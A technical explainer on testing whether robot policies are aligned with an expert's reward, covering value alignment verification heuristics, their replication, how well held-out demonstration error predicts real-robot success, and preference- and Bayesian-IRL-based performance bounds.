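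For comparison, they ran an older method that repeatedly picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume of the region of possible rewards. On its most thorough setting, this method took almost three hours per grid and chose only eight demonstrations, and the learner then went wrong in 19% of the states. The method stopped too early, partly because of how it handles ties. Once the demonstrations include two equally good actions in the same state, the remaining rewards lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the method treats the task as fully taught. A tester who measured her progress by volume would make the same mistake and leave out questions she needs.

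Accuracy figures from random robots can also mislead. In the example, 92% of robots with random weights are misaligned, so a tester who failed every robot without asking anything would be right 92% of the time. The share of misaligned robots that pass and the share of aligned robots that fail are more informative. When deterministic robots are tested for exact alignment, no aligned robot should fail under any of the three heuristics, because an aligned robot always gives an optimal answer.

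Even the share of misaligned robots that pass depends on which robots the researchers sample. Most random rewards are very different from the expert's and lead to mistakes in many states, which almost any test would catch. A robot trained to do the expert's task is more likely to be nearly right, with mistakes in a few unusual states. Suppose a robot goes wrong in only 1% of 10,000 states. If its mistakes are unrelated to the states the tester chose, a test of 17 states will miss every mistake 84% of the time.

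### The replication

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rewrote the code for the grid experiments from scratch. They also changed the task by making the reward a non-linear function of the features and giving the robot more actions. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports high accuracy, with few false positives and false negatives, for the different algorithms and heuristics. This makes it unlikely that the original results came from a programming error.

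Some heuristics handle a non-linear reward more easily than others. To find critical states, the tester needs only the expert's action values, which she can compute for any reward. ARP-bb and SCOT rely on inequalities in which weights multiply feature counts. If the reward includes, say, the product of two features, the tester has to add that product as a separate feature. She can do this only if she knows the forms of both the robot's reward and the expert's.

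Having more actions available in each state adds inequalities, so the test takes more work to design and may need more questions. It also makes the test harder to pass by luck. If each of ten tested states has one optimal action, a robot that chooses at random passes about once in a million attempts with four actions per state, and about once in a billion with eight.

The replication did not include the driving simulator that Brown and colleagues also used, so it provides no evidence about continuous states. Robots with random rewards also differ from the robots that are hardest to test, such as a cloned robot that fails only in states its demonstrations did not cover.

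### Choosing questions as the test goes on

All three heuristics fix the questions in advance, so the tester can reuse them for every robot. She might need fewer questions if she chose each one based on the robot's earlier answers. Some evidence on this comes from the reverse situation, in which a robot asks an expert for demonstrations to learn the expert's reward.

Brown and Niekum compared ways of choosing such questions on 100 random grids of 100 squares, using SCOT's demonstrations as a benchmark. Asking in the state where the learner was most unsure which action to take worked well at first, but after more questions it was no better than asking at random. Asking in the state where the learner's current best guess could lose the most, measured by the 95th percentile of its possible loss, came close to the benchmark.

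A tester can apply the same idea to a robot. After each answer, she works out which reward weights would explain everything the robot has done so far. She next asks about the state where robots with those weights could lose the most by the expert's standard. In the example, a robot that answers "long" at S might be aligned or might loiter, and a loitering robot loses 18 at D2, so she asks about D2 next. Being unsure what the robot will do in a state is not enough reason to ask about it, because the robot's choice there may not matter.

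Brown still treats this kind of testing as an open problem. Brown's 2025 slides, *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, list "Unit Tests for Reward and Policy Alignment" as a research goal and cite the 2021 paper. Unit tests are short automatic checks that programmers run on parts of their code.

### Trying a test on sample robots

The tester can also check how well a test works before she relies on it. She draws many rewards at random, computes the optimal policy for each, and keeps the robots that are misaligned. She knows their policies in every state, so she can see which of them her test would pass. If the test rejects all of 299 misaligned robots, she can say with 95% confidence that it passes at most 1% of the misaligned robots in that population. This holds only if she did not use the same 299 robots to design the test.

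The tester can use a separate sample of robots to choose the states. She starts with the state where the most robots go wrong, sets those robots aside, and repeats the process with the rest. This is the greedy method from SCOT, applied to robots instead of inequalities. In the building with the detour, she would first ask at D2, where half of all random robots stay, and then at S. She would never ask at D1, because no robot in the sample goes wrong there.

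The method requires the tester to solve one planning problem per sampled robot, which may take a lot of computation in a large task. In return, she can include robots that aren't rational, such as policies from early in training or cloned from too few demonstrations. The 1% then applies to new robots only if they go wrong in the same ways and with the same frequency as the robots she sampled.

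## Does agreement with an expert's recorded actions predict success on a real robot?

The heuristics for choosing states all need the value of each action under the expert's reward, but a tester working with a real robot seldom has a reward function. She usually has demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely. She can hold some out of the training data, give the robot's policy each recorded situation, and measure how far its action is from the person's. This takes no robot time, and she can reuse the recordings for every robot. But the recordings cover only states the expert visited, and the robot may not stay in those states.

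### Actions from a short list

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the robot chooses from a few actions at each step, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose also that at each step of the expert's runs, the robot would choose a different action at most 0.1% of the time. Until the robot first disagrees with the expert, it is in the same states the expert would be in. The chance that its first disagreement comes at any given step is therefore at most 0.1%, and the chance that it disagrees at all during the run is at most 10%. So at least 90% of the robot's runs go exactly as the expert's would.

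After a disagreement with the expert, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and it may do badly from then on. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the robot has a 0.1% chance of disagreeing at each step, and it loses at most one point per bad step. The chance of any disagreement is then at most 10%, and the robot loses at most 100 points if one happens, so its average loss is at most 10 points. In general, an error rate of p over H steps leads to an average loss of at most pH² points. With 1,000 steps and the same error rate, that limit is 1,000 points, which is no lower than the most the robot could lose by doing badly at every step.

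For tasks like this, a held-out demonstration is as informative as a run on the robot. If the robot agrees with the expert at every step of a successful demonstration, it would have produced the same run on its own. So the tester can count demonstrations with no disagreements as successful runs and use the same confidence bounds.

Most robot arms have continuous actions, such as joint speeds, and a robot almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example where a learner that sees n values of a smooth function can reduce its error to about 1/n and still be slightly wrong practically every time. Good and bad robots therefore both disagree with the expert at nearly every step, so the tester has to measure how large the errors are, but small errors don't give the same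 guarantee as rare ones.

### How small errors grow

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with a pair of systems that look the same in every demonstration. In one version of their example, the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the robot's action adds u to x and v to y. The next state is

- in the first system, x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u and y′ = −0.75x + v;
- in the second system, x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u and y′ = v.

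Both systems settle at zero without any control input. Each has an expert that brings it to zero in one step. The first expert uses u = −1.5x − 0.75y and v = 0.75x, and the second uses u = 0.875x − 0.75y and v = 0.

If every demonstration starts with x = 0, both experts do the same thing, u = −0.75y and v = 0, and the recordings are identical. A robot that copies them learns how to respond to y but not to x. Suppose it responds with u = ax − 0.75y for some number a. An error in x is then multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. These factors differ by 2.375, so whatever a is, at least one of them has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. In that system, a one-millimetre error grows to at least 31 millimetres after 20 steps and at least 96 centimetres after 40.

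The robot can destabilize a system that settles without help. In the first system, an error in x settles only because y pulls it back. The expert's actions cancel that pull in every demonstration, which does no harm while x is zero. The robot learns to cancel it too, so an error in x no longer settles.

The full proof adds an earlier step where the expert's action is hard to learn exactly, so the robot begins with a small error in x. On the expert's states, the robot's error can be as small as some ε that shrinks with the number of demonstrations. When the robot acts for itself, its error in the worse system is at least proportional to

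1.05ᴴ × ε,

up to a limit that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This holds for every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state and has the same random noise everywhere. It holds even for methods that know the cost function, because the missing information is about how the system behaves. If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, the factor can be 2ᴴ, and no kind of policy avoids it.

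These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove when they can't occur. The most useful condition for a tester is that the robot and its surroundings together are stable, so that the effect of a nudge shrinks to at most Cρᵗ of its size after t steps, with ρ below 1. If the robot's action also changes by at most L times the change in state, the extra cost of its runs is at most

C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

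times its total error on the expert's states. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this factor is 30 for a task of any length. The result also requires a cost that changes gradually with the state and action, so it doesn't cover a cup that either falls off the table or stays on it.

The tester can't check this stability from the demonstrations, because it depends on what happens to the robot after its own errors. Demonstrations help more if the expert's states are spread out enough to include corrections in every direction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth in that case, even if the system is unstable without the expert.

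### Acting without looking

Many current policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system settles by itself and the chunks are long enough. Between observations, the policy can't react badly to its own error, and the system has time to reduce it. In the first system above, an error in x left alone grows to 1.7 times its starting size and takes eight steps to fall below that size, so very short chunks would make things worse.

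Predicting many actions but using only the first doesn't give this protection, so the robot has to carry out the whole chunk. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that the same trained model succeeded far more often when it carried out slightly longer chunks. A tester should therefore score a policy over the chunk length it will use. But predictions usually get worse further into the future, so longer chunks can raise the measured error while making the robot more reliable.

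Chunks don't stabilize a system that is unstable by itself. For those systems, Zhang and colleagues randomly disturb the expert's movements during some of the demonstrations and record the action the expert intended. The recordings show how the expert recovers from small errors. A tester could also use them to compare the policy with the expert in states just off the expert's usual path.

### Early evidence from driving

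The mathematics doesn't show how often ordinary tasks behave this badly. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in a simulated town. They then compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with how often it reached its destination. The expert was an automatic driver with access to the full map.

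In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between squared steering error and success had a strength of just 0.39 among the half of the models with the lowest errors. It rose to 0.54 when the recorded drives included random disturbances, and to 0.77 when they also included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. Those views are roughly what a camera would record from a car no longer facing along the road, so this fits the idea that the tester needs to ask about states away from the expert's path.

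Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in all of them. The steering of the model that crashed was badly wrong for a moment in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

### Four kinds of policy on one arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling made a similar comparison on a physical robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball placed among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly, and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into one. SmolVLA and π0.5 refine noise similarly but start from large pretrained models. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a trained network, on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 runs on the robot.

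Diffusion Policy appears twice in the table because Cowling also trained it on "trimmed" demonstrations, which leave out the idle time before the demonstrator's first movement. A negative correlation means that lower error went with more success.

| Policy | Steps scored | Correlation of error with success | Expected from amount of data alone | Correlation with amount of data held fixed | Runs that never started |
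|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | 50 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 24 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 24 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often. But training on more demonstrations both lowers error and raises success, and this alone would produce correlations about as strong as those observed. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations was statistically significant. A tester who knew how many demonstrations each robot had learned from would have predicted success hardly any better by also measuring error. This is partly because each checkpoint had only about ten runs, so small differences in success between checkpoints are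 mostly chance.

Across the five rows of the table, policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. For policies trained on all 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. With five policies, this means that ranking them from highest error to lowest gives the same order as ranking them from most successful to least, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

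Some of this reversal comes from how Cowling measured the errors. The number of steps scored differs between policies, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. ACT, scored over 100 steps, would tend to have a larger error than Diffusion Policy, scored over 24, even if the two were equally good. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over the same number of steps. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its runs and π0.5 in 73%. These errors are too close to confirm that the ranking is reversed, but they do show that two policies with practically the same error can differ greatly in success.

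### Robots that never start

The difference in success rate between SmolVLA and π0.5 was almost entirely due to runs in which the arm never left its resting position. Among the runs in which the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%.

Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved in the end. A robot that gets stuck can even agree with more of the recorded actions than one that doesn't. Suppose that in the building with the flooded floor, the demonstrator always pauses at D2 for nine steps before going on. A robot that stays at D2 forever agrees with nine of the ten recorded actions there, while a robot that goes on at once agrees with only one. Yet by the expert's reward, the robot that goes on is perfect and the one that stays loses 18.

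The recordings of the arm began with such a pause. When Cowling removed it from the training data, four matched Diffusion Policy models went from 2 successes in 40 runs to 34 in 70. Their held-out scores got slightly worse, but the comparison isn't exact because trimming also removed the idle frames from the held-out demonstrations.

Lighting also contributed. Cowling recorded the demonstrations in brighter light than the room had during most of the tests. In a separate set of tests in brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. Recordings made under the training conditions can't show that a policy depends on those conditions.

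For SmolVLA, error on held-out demonstrations correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18). Among the runs that started, error had a correlation of −0.81 with success. Cowling concludes that the error is informative once the arm is moving. This is plausible, but the checkpoints again differed in the number of demonstrations they were trained on, and error tracked that number very closely. The −0.81 may therefore largely reflect the amount of data, like the correlations in the table.

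Cowling proposes a test for this failure that needs no robot runs. The tester would show the policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, when the arm is still at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet checked whether the result predicts how often a real arm starts moving.

### Loss and action error

The usual score during training is the validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out data. For policies that generate actions by refining noise, this differs from the error of their actions. The network learns to remove noise added to demonstrated actions, and the loss measures how well it does this at every noise level. The robot uses only the final action, after all the refinement steps.

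In Cowling's study, the validation loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, then rose two- to fivefold. Meanwhile, their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. A tester who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have stopped each of these runs a tenth of the way through training.

Loss on the training demonstrations is an even worse measure for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. A model trained on 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly and still usually fail on the robot. For ACT, the correlation between this loss and success was +0.86, so models that fitted their training data more closely tended to succeed less often.

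### Scoring only the moments that matter

Averaging error over a whole demonstration gives most of the weight to movements where precision hardly matters. A gripper carrying a bottle across a table can take a higher or lower path without harm, but it has to line up exactly with the bottle to grasp it. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures error only in the parts of a demonstration where accuracy strongly affects the outcome. These parts resemble the critical states in grid worlds, but there is no reward function here, so they can't be calculated from action values.

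An AI agent that can interpret images picks out these parts instead. It looks through the whole video of a demonstration, then checks frames spaced more closely around each possible start and end. It gets the same instructions for every task and no labelled examples. It looks for deliberate contact with an object, precise movement near a target, and visibly difficult or risky handling. A separate agent labels each demonstration.

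The method then brings the predicted actions closer to those the robot would execute. If the robot averages overlapping predictions when it runs, the test averages them too. The comparison also allows small differences in timing, so a grasp that comes a moment early doesn't count as a large error. The final score is the median of the squared errors.

Huang and colleagues tested the new measure on 27 checkpoints of policies for 49 simulated tasks. They varied the type of model, the amount of data and the length of training, among other things. The new measure had a rank correlation with success of −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. When only the amount of data varied, squared error ranked the policies almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90, while the new measure's correlation was −0.70.

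Most of the improvement comes from choosing the right moments. Restricting the ordinary error to the critical parts alone strengthened the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. Shifting the selected parts by up to 40% of their length hardly changed the results.

They also tested policies in conditions that differed from the training data, using validation demonstrations from those new conditions. The table gives the rank correlations and the drop in success rate from picking the policy with the lowest error instead of the most successful one.

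| Conditions | Correlation, ordinary error | Correlation, critical parts | Success lost, ordinary error | Success lost, critical parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | −0.61 | −0.87 | 42.5 points | 0 points |
| Objects in new positions | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 points | 0 points |
| New background and table surface | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |
| New tasks | −0.36 | −0.69 | 12 points | 12 points |

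The correlations for new surroundings and new tasks are hard to interpret because many of the policies almost never succeeded, which left little difference in success to predict. Even so, a tester who used agreement with the expert to choose a policy for an unfamiliar task would often choose the wrong one.

Huang and colleagues compared policies on a physical arm in four tasks, each with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar surroundings. The new measure ranked the policies better than ordinary error did in five of the eight settings, equally well in two and worse in one. Each ranking covers only four policies, trained on 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of object and environment. A measure unrelated to success would rank four policies perfectly with probability 1 in 24, so a single perfect correlation is weak evidence.

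The results were least consistent for folding a towel and unplugging a cable, where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. A robot that learned one person's style has a large error when its actions are compared with another person's, even if it does the task equally well. The comparison has the same weakness in the example of the building with two equally good dry routes.

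### Giving early mistakes more weight

Restricting the score to important moments still treats each moment separately. If the robot would have dropped the cup at the third second, the actions it chooses for the images recorded at the tenth second don't matter, because it would never see those images. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) reduces the weight of every moment after a large error.

The method first sets a tolerance for error. It finds moments in the successful recordings that resemble the present one and measures how much the recorded actions differ from each other there. The tolerance is large where those actions vary a lot and small where they hardly vary, as in careful placement. An action within the tolerance scores 1. If there is only one kind of movement to score, an action at twice the tolerance scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

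The method then computes the running product of the scores at each step and averages these products. Suppose the robot scores 0.37 on one step of a ten-step recording and 1 on the rest. The average is 0.43 if the low score comes at the second step and 0.87 if it comes at the ninth. An ordinary mean of the scores would be 0.94 in both cases.

Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks and then in 1,800 runs on a physical arm, with ten checkpoints of two kinds of policy on three tasks each. In simulation, the new score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with success, where 1 would be perfect. Squared error tended slightly to rank less successful checkpoints above more successful ones. On the physical arm, validation loss and squared error both showed this tendency strongly for Diffusion Policy, while the new score ranked its checkpoints broadly in line with their success.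 For π0.5, validation loss and squared error predicted success moderately well, and the new score predicted it better.

One experiment shows that disturbances with the same effect on average error can have very different effects on success. The researchers disturbed the actions of a trained box-packing policy in two ways, matched so that average squared error worsened by about 2.5% in both cases. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points. Larger disturbances only at delicate moments, such as aligning the lid, lowered it by 40 points. The new score worsened by 1% with the small disturbances and 53% with the larger ones.

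The reported correlations may be higher than a tester would get on a new task, because Kim and colleagues adjusted the settings for each task. With the same settings for every simulated task, the average correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The tolerance is also only a guess about which errors the robot can recover from. Experts may vary their actions widely at a given moment because they can correct any of them later, but the robot may not be able to.

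### Plugging in a cable

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, searched more widely for a measure that could replace robot runs. They trained 281 policies for a five-fingered hand to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another, and ran about 1,700 trials. They then computed 67 measures from held-out demonstrations, including validation loss and many kinds of distance between the robot's actions and the demonstrator's.

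With so many measures, some will correlate with success by chance, so Abbas and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They also required each correlation to keep its sign when they left out any single policy. Only five measures passed, and only among 21 checkpoints of one kind of policy. Their correlations with successful insertion were between −0.70 and −0.80. For the same checkpoints, validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success, indistinguishable from zero.

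All five measures that passed describe how short and smooth the robot's predicted path is, and they are so similar that they amount to one measure. None of the measures of distance from the demonstrator's actions passed. A policy whose predictions jump from one frame to the next tends to hover at the socket and miss it. The tester can see these jumps without comparing them with the expert's actions.

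No measure predicted whether the hand would pick up the plug. Abbas and colleagues suggest that failed pickups begin when the fingers first touch the plug. In a recording, the plug moves as it did in the demonstrator's grasp, regardless of what the robot would have done.

### Uses for held-out error

Error on held-out demonstrations is a good sign of whether a policy is still learning from its data. Cowling found that ACT stopped improving by this measure within 20% to 40% of its training time, while Diffusion Policy with 100 or more demonstrations was still improving at the end. Testers can also use the error to spot broken training runs and wrong data files, because these stand out from otherwise similar runs. Neither use requires knowing how often the robot will succeed.

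Using the error to choose which policies to test on the robot is riskier. Abbas and colleagues recommend using smoothness to shortlist checkpoints of one kind, and Kim and colleagues recommend their score for choosing between checkpoints. Cowling advises against using held-out error even for shortlisting, because it would have ranked the worst policy first. The newer scores have done better than plain error within a family of similar policies, so a tester with dozens of checkpoints from one training run could reasonably use them. The evidence is much weaker for comparing different kinds of policy, and changing the scoring horizon can reverse the ranking.

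None of these scores estimates the success rate, so even the top-ranked policy may fail most of the time. They also can't show failures that begin outside the recordings, such as an arm that never starts, a grasp that slips at first contact, or a small error that the robot's own corrections make worse. A good score is therefore heuristic evidence, and testers have to run the robot to get a bound on its performance.

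Choosing a checkpoint from recordings has one statistical advantage. If the tester picks one checkpoint by its score on held-out recordings and then runs it, the confidence bounds from those runs are valid because she didn't use the runs to choose it. If she instead runs ten checkpoints ten times each and keeps the best, its success rate in those runs will usually overstate its true rate. For example, if all ten have a true success rate of 50%, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds eight or more times. She would need fresh runs of the chosen checkpoint to estimate its true rate without this bias.

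## Can a test be built when the expert cannot write down a reward function?

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't require a reward function, but even the best score gives no bound. Most tests that give proofs or bounds start from the expert's reward weights, and few people could say how many points a robot should lose for crossing a stretch of flooded floor. Most people could say which of two routes they prefer, or show a robot the route they would take. The tester can infer a reward function from either, but the inference adds its own errors.

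### From preferences to a test

Brown and colleagues turn a person's preferences into a test in five steps:

1. Ask the person to compare pairs of trajectories. A program picks each pair for the information it expects from the answer, and keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights.
2. Delete duplicate questions.
3. Estimate each question's value gap, which is how much better the preferred trajectory is under the average of the inferred weights. Delete the question if the gap is below ε.
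4. Delete redundant questions by linear programming.
5. Put the remaining questions to the robot, which passes if it gives the person's answer to all of them.

Each answer gives one inequality on the weights, and together these inequalities approximate the aligned reward polytope. The method doesn't require listing every state and action, so it also works when states are continuous.

The first errors come from the person's answers. If 5% of them are wrong, a test that keeps six at random contains at least one wrong answer 26% of the time, and a robot with exactly the expert's weights then fails. The third step removes some of these mistakes. When the inferred weights rank a pair the opposite way from the person, the estimated gap is negative, so this step drops the question even at ε = 0. Deleting duplicates does little harm, because the repeated answers have already affected the distribution.

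The third step also adds errors, even when the inferred weights are perfect, because the gap between two trajectories is a poor measure of the value a robot would lose. With ε = 2 in the flooded building, this step deletes the question that compares leaving D2 at once with waiting one step, because the gap is only 1.8. The loitering robot can then pass, as it did when the tester looked only for single actions that lose more than ε. But a question that compares the short route with a two-step wait at D2 has a gap of 3.7 and stays in the test, so the careful robot fails even though it is exactly aligned.

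Brown and colleagues also suggest a filter that allows for uncertainty about the weights. It deletes a question if the probability that its gap exceeds ε is below δ. They say each surviving question has a gap above ε with probability 1 − δ, but the rule as printed guarantees only a probability of δ. With δ = 0.05, a question with a 6% chance of a gap above ε would survive, so the cut-off should be 1 − δ.

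The fourth step is harmless only if the robot and the expert share the same features, as with the earlier preference tests.

Questions that are good for learning a person's weights may also be the wrong ones for a test. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compares choosing questions for the information they give about the weights with choosing them by regret, which means looking for cases where a wrong guess would hurt performance the most. In a driving task, the regret method had larger errors in the weights but produced equally good paths. In another task, both methods estimated the weights badly, but the average path error was about 0.05 after five questions with the regret method and about 0.15 after eight with the information method. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from demonstrations, identifies which features they left uncertain, and asks preference questions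 about those.

### What a preference tells the tester

The program in the first step needs an assumption about how people compare trajectories, usually that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) finds that a different assumption fits people's answers better, namely that they prefer the trajectory with less regret, which is how far a trajectory falls short of the best the robot could have done.

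The difference matters when the tester shows short clips. Suppose there are two clips, each one step long. The first shows a robot leaving the hazard for the goal, and the second shows a robot staying at D2. The second clip has the higher reward, −1 against −10. But the first robot made no mistake, since the hazard offers only one action, while the second lost 1.8 by staying. An expert who judges the robots' decisions will prefer the first clip. A program written on the assumption that the expert compares total reward will then infer that the expert prefers the hazard to dry floor.

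If transitions are deterministic, the tester can avoid this by showing pairs of complete trajectories that start in the same state. The regret of a complete trajectory is the best value attainable from its start minus its total reward. Both trajectories in a pair have the same best attainable value, so the two models rank them the same way.

### The driving experiment

Brown and colleagues tried the procedure in a driving simulator, where each question showed two paths for a car near another vehicle. A simulated person with randomly drawn weights answered the questions. They repeated the experiment ten times, built tests from the first 10, 25, 50 or 100 answers, and varied ε from 0 to 5.

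The researchers drew 100,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution around the true weights and used them as the "robots". They adjusted the distribution's spread so that about half the robots were aligned, which meant that a test that failed every robot would be only about 50% accurate. Robots drawn this way are harder to tell apart than robots with completely random weights.

The best tests were 100% accurate. More answers improved accuracy, but going beyond 50 added little. One of the 100% accurate tests needed only six of the 100 questions the synthetic person had answered.

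However, accuracy here was measured against more questions of the same kind. A robot counted as aligned if, in a pool of over 1,000 questions, it agreed with the true weights on every one with a large enough gap, and the test questions came from the same elicitation. The experiment shows that six well-chosen answers can predict a thousand others, but not how much value the robots would have lost, because none of them drove. An aligned robot could also count as misaligned if the pool included comparisons like the one with the two-step wait. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could have planned a policy for each of a few hundred robots and measured its loss from many starting states.

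### The pilot with real preferences

In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves. Nobody knew the true weights, so they sampled the test robots' weights from around the average of the inferred weights. They computed an optimal trajectory for each robot and called the robot aligned if the trajectory looked reasonable to them.

Accuracy peaked at 72%, with ε at around 1. At lower values of ε, the test failed too many robots that the researchers considered aligned. Raising ε further removed so many questions that the test passed too many misaligned robots. The 72% is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best ε using the same robots on which they measured accuracy. With a roughly balanced set of robots, random guessing would give 50%.

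It is unclear how much of the other 28% came from errors in the test. Brown and colleagues call their own labelling "unjustified", because one trajectory doesn't show what a robot would do in states it rarely reaches. If the test correctly fails a robot for its behaviour in such states, the result still counts as an error. The pilot is evidence that real preferences carry some usable information, but it doesn't measure how often such a test would pass a robot with a large loss.

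### Bounding regret from demonstrations

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) came closer to measuring lost value in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked when a robot has seen enough demonstrations to be confident in its policy. The robot doesn't need to know the expert's reward, because it checks its policy against many rewards that could explain what the expert did.

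It starts from a prior, a distribution over rewards before any demonstrations, and assumes that the expert picks action a in state s with probability

e^(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ∗(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after the demonstrations. The robot draws many rewards from it and, for each one, computes its normalised regret:

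(V∗ − Vπ) / (V∗ − V_random).

Here each V is averaged over starting states, and V_random is the value of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. A score of 0 is optimal, and 1 is as bad as acting at random. In the flooded building, starting from S, the slipping robot scores 0.08 and the hasty robot scores 1.66.

The robot sorts the regrets and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th. This gives a bound that holds for 95% of the plausible rewards, which is more cautious than an average over them. To allow for sampling error, with 1,000 sampled rewards it takes about the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. If that regret is below the chosen limit, the robot stops asking for demonstrations.

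A tester can do the same for a robot that someone else trained, since the method works for any policy whose value she can compute. She could also get the posterior from preferences, because the later steps don't depend on how she got it. Brown's 2025 slides list performance bounds from any type of human feedback as a research goal.

### What the bound depends on

The 95% is the probability that the regret is below the limit, provided the prior and the model of the expert's mistakes are right. A tester usually wants to know this probability, and the earlier tests on sampled actions don't give it. If the assumptions hold, she can also check after every demonstration without weakening the guarantee. If the assumptions are wrong, the correction for sampling error doesn't protect her.

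To see how much they matter, suppose the tester knows the expert's weights for dry floor and the goal but not for the hazard, and sees the expert take the long route once. The robot she is testing also takes the long route and goes on at D2, so it loses value only if the hazard weight is above −2.8. The table gives the 95% bound on the robot's loss from S, in ordinary reward units and without the sampling correction.

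| Prior for the hazard weight | Assumed β | Chance that the short route is better | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −20 to 0 | 1 | 4% | 0 |
| Uniform from −20 to 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.23 |
| Uniform from −5 to 0 | 1 | 30% | 1.63 |

The robot and the demonstration are the same in all three rows. In the first row, one demonstration was enough because the prior already gave the long route an 86% chance of being better. More demonstrations usually reduce the influence of the prior, but they don't correct a wrong β or a missing feature. The bound also covers only an average over starting states, not every state.

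### How well the bound worked

In grids of 25 squares with four features, the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and were almost always correct. Trinh and colleagues then used four simulated tasks: a grid, a simple driving task, a lunar lander, and a robot that must avoid lava. They compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones, one that stops when the learned policy no longer changes and one that stops when the policy agrees with held-out expert actions.

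A rule's F1 score is 1 when it never stops too early and never misses a policy that is good enough. In the grid and driving tasks, the proposed rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Across the tasks, it scored significantly higher than the rule based on an unchanging policy, but not the held-out rule. Letting the robot choose where to ask for the next demonstration reduced the number of demonstrations by about another 13% in the grid and driving tasks.

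Older guarantees need far more data. Abbeel and Ng's method would need about 1.6 million demonstrations for a normalised regret of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Those guarantees don't rely on a prior over rewards, though, so part of the reduction in data comes from assuming one.

When the researchers made some demonstrations suboptimal, the rule was still right more than 95% of the time until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False positives stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal.

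In a study with 11 people, the limit on normalised regret was 0.3. The rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task, while the other rules needed 45% to 69%. People's demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in the grid and 8% in the driving task. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, higher than the policies from the other rules, but the differences were not statistically significant. They based these ratings on a display of the policy, so the ratings don't directly measure regret.

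Trinh and colleagues offer a second version for a tester who already has a baseline policy. It bounds the relative improvement over the baseline, (Vπ − V_base) / V_base, and works only when the baseline's value is positive. From S, the hasty robot has a value of −1.90 and the careful robot 4.58, so replacing the hasty robot with the careful one would count as a change of −341%.

The main practical difficulty is computing the posterior, because each proposed reward requires solving a planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by sampling action values and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier than calculating action values from rewards.

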